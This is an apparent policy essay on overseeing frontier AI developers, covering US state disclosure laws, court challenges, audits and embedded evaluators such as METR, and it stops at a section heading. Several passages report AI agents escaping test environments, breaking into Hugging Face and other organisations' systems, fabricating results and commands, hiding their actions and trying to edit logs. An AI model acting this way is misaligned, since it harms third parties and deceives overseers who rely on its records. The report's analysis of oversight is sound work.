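In September 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him DIGIT's first full-time employee. WRFA reports that more full-time staff will follow, and that people at the department with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. Large developers will pay assessments to the office. The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

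The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some of them work on the most capable models. Others work on areas ranging from research policy to ordinary consumer products. The number of people who read the reports in California is harder to establish. Bommasani, a lead author of the report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

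*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. If each files an internal-use summary every three months, an agency receives 20 a year, and one person could read them all. Judging whether a summary makes sense is much harder. A reader has to recognize that a biological test was too easy, or that a company has stopped reporting a result it used to report, and most people with that skill work for developers or could earn far more if they did.

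### Different detail for different readers

Kolt and colleagues proposed a way to give each reader only the detail that reader needs. They divide what a developer knows into three categories:

- **Development and deployment**, including training methods, data, hardware and upcoming training runs, would go only to government.
- **Risks and harms**, including test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts.
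- **Mitigations**, such as safeguards, monitoring and staff screening, would go to the same three groups.

If a model helped a user write malware, other developers would learn what the user did and how the safeguards failed, which they could use to test their own models. They would not learn about the model's architecture, training or computing power. Officials would receive all of this information. Kolt and colleagues would also divide information within government, so that biosecurity specialists might see evidence that a cybersecurity agency did not.

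Removing the developer's name from a report would protect the developer from embarrassment and make it more willing to report. Kolt and colleagues consider this suitable for the versions that competitors and outside experts read, while government would normally see the names. They acknowledge that readers may work out who filed a report from the tests it describes. Readers are likely to manage this when there are only about five companies. In July, for example, they would have recognized the developer from an anonymous account of models escaping a hacking test and breaking into a website that hosts AI models.

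The categories also overlap. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a method for aligning a model, which can be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability. A company could keep the method from competitors by describing it as a capability.

Some of this design has become law, though seldom in the form they proposed.

| Information | Readers that Kolt and colleagues propose | Readers under US state law |
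|---|---|---|
| Training data | Government | Everyone, as a summary (California's AB 2013) |
| Hardware and upcoming training runs | Government | No general duty to disclose |
| Test results | Government, developers, experts | Everyone, as a summary, once the model is out |
| Risks from internal use | Government, developers, experts | The state agency |
| Incidents | Government, developers, experts | The state agency, and others it may choose; combined or summarized once a year |
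| Safeguards | Government, developers, experts | Everyone, through the framework |

SB 53 restricts access to the information, allows limited sharing between agencies and provides for anonymized annual reports. New York's research centre involves outside experts, but only to help the state. No US state has a channel through which developers receive one another's confidential incident reports. Other developers are the most able to use a warning, but they may have to wait for the annual report or hope that the company reporting the incident publishes the warning itself.

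Government also receives much less than Kolt and colleagues intended, since they wanted officials to see more than anyone else. In California, a confidential incident report gives officials four items, including the date and a short description, while the public model report may run to hundreds of pages. The EU is closer to what they intended, because its AI Office receives the full justification for a release and the public sees a summary at most.

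### Public or confidential

Publication brings in people an agency could not hire. Arnold and Llerena observed that many of the best questions after the Hugging Face breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They could contribute because they had the facts. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, makes a broader case for public disclosure in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its brief defending California's training-data law. The brief argues that large companies control access to information about how their systems work and affect public debate, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as citizens as well as customers. Publication also lets a court or an investor use the information without waiting for an agency to act.

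Kolt and colleagues list the risks of disclosure. Competitors could copy commercially sensitive work, and a candid report could damage the developer's reputation or help someone sue it. An attacker might learn how to get past a safeguard or which weaknesses to look for. These risks are not equally good reasons for secrecy. Embarrassing a careless company is part of how disclosure is meant to work, but a report that explains how a model improved a pathogen puts the public at risk.

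Trade secrets fall in between, because only the company knows how valuable they are. In its challenge to AB 2013, Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, argued that the law forced it to give up trade secrets. The judge accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its data or methods were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

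Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the law should generally be sceptical of companies' claims that they need secrecy. They discuss software that makes or guides decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a loan or a job interview. Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or applicants would game it. Cofone and Strandburg treat the company as an imperfect agent of the public, with its own reasons to hide bias or poor work. Its claim to need secrecy may be true, but it may also be a way to avoid scrutiny, so the company should not have the final say.

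They propose starting with information that reveals no secrets, such as how often the system makes each type of error and how those errors are distributed across different groups. Suspicious patterns would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to explain the pattern or justify its secrecy. What it disclosed next could depend on who would receive the information. They conclude that companies can justify much less secrecy than people commonly assume once a regulator can order partial, staged or restricted disclosure. They add that competitors who learn from a disclosure may build something better, which is a loss to the company but not necessarily to society.

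This reasoning carries over to frontier AI only in part. A lender makes thousands of decisions, so its errors form a pattern, but nobody can calculate an error rate for catastrophes that have not happened. An overseer would need other warning signs that are easy to check, perhaps the number of times a test environment failed or the share of planned tests a company completed. The harm from a leak is also larger. An applicant who games a credit score gets a loan they should not have, whereas a terrorist who learns how to defeat a biological safeguard could kill people. That risk is a reason to choose carefully who receives the information, but it does not justify withholding it from a cleared official with a secure computer.

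Someone still has to check what the company removes from its disclosures. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Khan criticizes a similar list in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation as "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes that the developer file a complete version with a regulator and that somebody independent settle disputes over redactions. That would cost little, and it would give the public some reason to believe that the redactions protect sensitive information, such as details about pathogens.

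### Whether disclosure speeds up the race

Disclosure could also make developers less careful by showing them how close their competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines this with a model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s; otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e (for enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

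Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth s × (1 − e). The trailing team therefore cuts its safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To keep its lead, the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

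When e is 1, a team that knows it is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that knows it is 0.2 ahead chooses only 0.2. If each team instead knows only its own capability, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team chooses s = c/(1 + e), where c is its capability. A team with a capability of 0.9 then chooses 0.45 however far behind its competitor is. Revealing capabilities therefore makes that team's AI safer if its lead is 0.8 and more dangerous if its lead is 0.2.

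The average effect depends on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. These are the winner's average safety levels with e at 0.5:

| Range of capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

In the first row, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by taking risks, and revealing capabilities helps. In the second row, skill matters more, and revealing capabilities does slight harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasize a more pessimistic comparison, with teams that do not even know their own capabilities. Those teams are the safest of all, but no law could produce that situation because a developer will always test its own models.

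*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A lead improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, and a race is more "decisive" when a small lead improves that chance more. Here too, rivals that discover a wide gap compete less, and rivals that discover a narrow one cut corners. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous in the model than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive.

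In ordinary competition, an AI company that releases its model a month late can still sell it. But a developer might believe that a small lead in automated research would soon become permanent, and news that a competitor was almost level would then give it a reason to hurry. The capabilities of unreleased models are therefore the most dangerous thing to publish, which is a good argument for sending internal-use summaries to an agency in confidence. This argument applies much less to released models, whose capabilities any competitor can measure by buying access.

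Neither model lets teams reveal their safety levels before acting, so neither directly shows what happens when developers disclose their safeguards. Knowing that a competitor has kept its safeguards could reassure a company that it can keep its own and still compete. But a ruthless company could use the same information to work out how few safeguards it needs to drop to win. Disclosing safeguards is therefore safer when a law sets a minimum or punishes companies for breaking their published commitments. Kolt and colleagues make the related point that developers may avoid reporting unless they are sure their competitors will also take part.

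The theory suggests publishing safeguards and keeping the capabilities of unreleased models confidential. Kolt and colleagues, however, would let participating competitors see evidence of dangerous capabilities. That would help them prepare, but it could also make them rush in a close and decisive race.

### Whether the government can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment protects companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced, so a company can challenge a disclosure law in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three tests a judge might apply:

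- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws survive it.

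California lost an important case under the first test. Its 2022 law AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year to the Attorney General on how they moderated content. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and give figures on the posts they had flagged. The company that owns X, formerly Twitter, sued. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and sided with the state, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in September 2024.

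In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), California defended the law as a transparency measure, and Judge Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, were a different kind of speech. The reports would make a company reveal its views on politically divisive subjects. The law was also not narrowly tailored, because California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them publish definitions. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforced them.

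xAI's case will test how far this reasoning reaches into AI. It sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they help the public decide whether to use or rely on xAI's model. He applied intermediate scrutiny, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

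Bernal also distinguished disclosure to the public from reporting to the government, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, a duty to inform the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A requirement to report confidentially to an agency may therefore be easier to defend than a requirement to publish. But the law in the X case failed even though the platforms' reports went to the Attorney General.

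The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

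The climate decision may matter more to those laws than the xAI case does. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court blocked the state from requiring reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, which a company can often only estimate, and on the financial risks of climate change. The court held that the risk reports forced companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state.

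By the same reasoning, a court would probably accept a duty to disclose the date of an incident or the result of a test. A summary of catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable, because it predicts an uncertain future under headings legislators chose. The state could reply that a developer is describing its own product, whereas the climate reports covered future laws, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. It could also point out that whether a model helps people make pathogens is a less partisan question than climate policy, though AI safety has become more partisan. The climate ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports too, and the disagreement could lead the Supreme Court to take the case.

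Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to the product instead of judgements. This is sensible legal advice, but it is at odds with the purpose of overseeing a developer's conduct, because an overseer wants to know why a company released a model or weakened a commitment. The *X Corp.* opinion gives a company's reasons more protection than its policies, so SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to a framework may be among the law's most useful provisions and also among the hardest to defend in court. Requirements to disclose what a company did, such as which tests it ran and when a manager approved the release, should be easier to defend.

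### When the overseer falls short

An overseer that receives the right information may still use it badly, for example through capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Khan notes that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually a developer. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop some of its measurements together with the companies it measures. CAISI would gain expertise it lacks, but the companies would help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan recommends that the agency consult the public and give reasons for each change, which would let outsiders see who had asked for the change.

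Lack of capacity can have much the same effect as capture, even if no one intends it. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before its release but could not block the release. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, and so would gain from the agency's shortage of staff. State agencies have no such deadline, but a report they don't read has no more effect than a late evaluation. Agencies also have to keep what they receive secure. If all four recipients hold descriptions of the same model's dangerous abilities, an attacker needs to break into only the least secure of them.

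The overseer's goals may also differ from the public's. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and CalMatters reports that critics fault it for leaving out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. An official who follows the law may therefore ignore the harms that many citizens care about most. Officials may also have political aims. xAI claimed that AB 2013 was really meant to root out certain biases in training data. Bernal rejected this because the evidence came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the law mentioned bias. Another legislature, however, might write a law with that aim.

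Kolt and colleagues warn that the intended recipients of information could misuse it. A security agency that learns of a model with exceptional hacking ability might want to use it, and would then have a reason to keep the report from anyone who might restrict the model. Sending reports to more than one body and publishing whatever can safely be public both make this harder. Requiring agencies to account for their own decisions would also help. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report describing the incidents it reviewed, but it does not have to explain what it did about them.

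## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

A developer's own staff run its tests, write its reports and decide what to leave out. The agency that receives a report usually has nothing to compare it with. California can fine a company for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but someone first has to discover that it is false. Omissions are harder to discover because there is no specific statement to check.

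### Procedure, accuracy and safety

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test a hundred times, before each release, whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. Its model report then states that the model gave useful help in four runs. An auditor could use the company's records to check procedure (whether it ran the test a hundred times) and accuracy (whether the model helped in four runs), but the records can't settle whether a model that helps that often is safe to release. If the framework sets the limit at fifty successful runs, the company can follow its procedure, report the result accurately and still release a dangerous model.

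An accurate disclosure must also be complete, and completeness takes a different kind of check. An auditor can test whether a statement is true by tracing it from the report back to the record behind it, but has to start with the records to find what the report left out. This works only if the developer did not choose which records the auditor reads. Suppose 1% of many thousands of test runs gave alarming results and the developer left all of them out of the report. An auditor who reads 100 runs at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^100), and reading 300 raises the chance to about 95%. If the developer selects the 300 runs, the auditor may find none.

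### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with SB 315's rules on frameworks and model reports. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement.

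This is an audit of procedure. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. The law does not require an opinion on whether the models are safe. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company that promises "appropriate testing" will pass more easily than one that promises a hundred runs and completes ninety, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The audit would still fill a gap, because SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding but does not assign anyone to check whether the developer followed it.

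Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law requires the developer to send the redacted version to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can request access to the rest. National Law Review instead describes them as receiving the full report. The difference could matter because officials may not know which redactions to question.

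### California's register of auditors

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 do not go as far. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, audits under SB 813 can check whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity alongside its registry. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Mission Local notes that SB 53 does not require this either, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits.

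A registry of auditors does little by itself to verify a disclosure, but it would be useful if California later required audits. The state could assign qualified auditors from the list and remove any who signed false reports.

### External evaluation in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a check on whether a model is safe. A company that signs it agrees to have independent external evaluators assess each new frontier model, and reassess its most capable ones at least every six months afterwards. The evaluators should have enough information, staff and computing power, and adequate access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days with the model before release.

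A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer makes both judgements first, although the AI Office can question them. The developer also appoints the evaluators. Measure 7.4 requires the model report to include any available reports by the evaluators and lets them control the publication of their findings, but only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could therefore limit publication through the contract.

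### A proposed standard for audits

These rules differ widely in how much a checker can see. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarizes a 2026 report of the same name that proposes a common standard. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. Such an audit checks whether claims are accurate and evaluates the company's systems and practices, so Illinois's law requires only part of one.

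The report proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. The first level, AAL-1, would be the minimum, and the leading developers would aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Auditors would assess the whole organization instead of one model at a time, and would keep monitoring it between releases. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest, limit their financial dependence on clients and observe cooling-off periods.

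The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Without such a body, the public has to trust the auditor much as it now has to trust the developer. The report cites the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did much of the safety certification itself, as an example of what can go wrong.

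### Embedded assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders more access than any of these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

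Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. The team cannot see customer data or communications with lawyers. It does not normally see the models' architecture either, because the evaluators may also work for other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. METR staff outside the team cannot see the team's work.

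METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. Other evaluators have weaker terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission, but those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, may not.

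OpenAI made its own arrangements in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Even a short delay could mean that a warning is published after a release, too late to affect the decision.

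Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties close enough that an accountant might have to decline an audit.

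The objection about authority is the most serious. More staff could solve the second problem, and the way METR is funded partly answers the third. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so it would not lose a fee by criticizing a developer. But it accepts free access and computing credits, and it could not do this work if companies stopped giving it access.

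### What METR learned from non-public material

Before these arrangements began, METR had already worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside companies. The four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information. The Decoder reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents escaped test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

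METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models and publishes a redacted version. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would have trusted it too much.

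A review in October shows more clearly what outsiders can gain from access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from model misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This gives little reassurance about later models, because limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

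The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published version could therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even if every statement in that version was true.

Jurkovic and colleagues reached these conclusions using only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

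Two studies published on 5 November drew on much more information, including about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold constrains a developer only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, and METR was unsure even with the company's data.

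In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The theory of AI races gives that reason some support, at least when the race is close, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

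### The limits OpenAI set on the Hugging Face investigation

When a developer invites investigators in, it can also decide what they may investigate. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

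The agreement barred the investigators from assessing any other question, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and how well the company had investigated it and planned to prevent another. The main question about developer misalignment in this case is whether OpenAI took appropriate action on what it knew and when, and according to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine it.

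OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The monitoring alert on 27 June and the outage on 5 July fell within the period, but the seven questions did not cover how managers responded to them.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their report therefore does not confirm OpenAI's timeline of its own decisions, though a reader could easily assume that it does.

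Even on the permitted questions, the answers depended on which records OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, it selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the investigators' understanding of what happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back to fill the gaps. If it had not, they would have published a less accurate report, even though the transcripts behind it were authentic.

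The investigators could not query the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They warn that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that other mistakes probably remain.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, although METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In a footnote to the report, METR writes that it also needs strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew its investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators would reduce this pressure, because a company could not respond to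 a harsh report by keeping them out next time.

### The auditor's pay and selection

An experiment in India measured how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe working with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. They made four changes:

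- Auditors no longer competed for clients, because the experimenters assigned them to plants at random.
- A central pool paid them a fixed fee, so the money no longer came directly from the plant.
- Independent teams repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new terms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, which suggests that the terms mattered more than the choice of auditors.

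Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Those polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. More truthful reporting therefore reduced pollution in a setting where the overseer could act on the reports.

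AI audit rules contain very little of this design.

| Change in Gujarat | Illinois audit | EU external evaluation | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer hires them | No, the developer appoints them | No, Anthropic chose METR |
| Payment from a central pool | No | Not required | No, but METR takes no fee |
| Random repeat checks | Not required | Not required, though the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Not required |
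| Extra pay for accuracy | No | No | No |

Illinois bans fees that depend on the findings, but the auditor still depends on the client for future work. If an audit costs $2 million a year, the auditor earns that amount whatever it reports, but a harsh report might lose it the next four years' work, worth $8 million. Losing a client would also hurt an AI auditor more than it hurt auditors in Gujarat, because there are so few frontier developers.

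A central pool would be the easiest change to copy, and New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office. Random assignment would be harder, because it needs several qualified auditors who can keep secrets and have no ties to the developers.

The Gujarat experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how well a pool would work on its own. Pollution also has a true value that a second team can measure. An inspector could similarly repeat a sample of a developer's tests or compare its logs with its report, and an auditor could earn more for accuracy on these points. A judgement that a model is safe cannot be checked against a true value, so the Gujarat design suits audits of procedure and accuracy better than evaluations of safety.

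### Employees as a second source

Employees may know, without an access agreement, that a report is false or incomplete. SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. Large developers must also give them a way to report internally and anonymously.

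Other employees in California are protected when they report that the company has broken a law, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow the framework. The main gap is that this protection doesn't cover employees outside the risk team who report a danger that breaks no law.

When agents used the unauthorized message board in June, nobody had suffered harm, and OpenAI may not have broken any law. If an OpenAI engineer who saw this had told the Attorney General, SB 53 would probably not have protected them from dismissal unless their job included managing catastrophic risk. Even a risk specialist would have needed reasonable cause to think that the agents' behaviour posed a catastrophic danger.

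Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism seems fair, although "illusion" goes too far because anyone who reports a breach of the law is protected. SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Leaving contractors out matters because developers do not build all their evaluations themselves.

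Illinois's SB 315 protects a similar group but gives them more places to report, including the state emergency management agency and a hotline run by the Attorney General. It also bans retaliation against employees who disclose any violation of the law in good faith. That ban is not limited to disclosures to particular recipients, so it may cover disclosures to journalists. National Law Review reports that the whistleblower protections begin in January 2028, but SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and expressly delays only its framework and audit duties.

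The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than California's law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, whatever their role. They could report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and double back pay. The engineer in the example would have a much better claim under this bill. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

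Several employees resigned in autumn 2026 and made their concerns public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). A few weeks later David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led the team writing the safety reports for each major launch. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lay in their culture, deeper than specific rules or laws. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

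Robinson's job makes his judgement hard to dismiss, because he knew how OpenAI produced its safety reports. He did not think the reports made the company careful enough. However, an auditor cannot check a complaint about culture against a log, and people who resign may have their own reasons to criticize the company. thezvi adds that the last report Robinson led, on OpenAI's Astra model, already showed that things were badly wrong. If so, OpenAI disclosed the problem, but disclosure was not enough to fix it.

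### What the developer has not discovered

A report that honestly discloses everything a company knows can still leave out facts that nobody there has found. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. An auditor who had compared the July disclosure with everything Anthropic's staff knew at the time would have found nothing wrong with it.

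Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found no other incident as serious as those four. Preparing for an outside check had revealed the gap, which is a good argument for giving assessors raw records. But the fourth incident was already in those records and went unnoticed until someone looked.

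Records can also be false without the developer knowing. METR estimates that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had faked some of the commands shown in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents also tried to edit or delete earlier entries. METR saw no sign that they succeeded but could not rule it out. OpenAI and its investigators relied on the same logs, so a successful edit could have misled both.

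## Penalties for non-disclosure and the incentive to avoid testing

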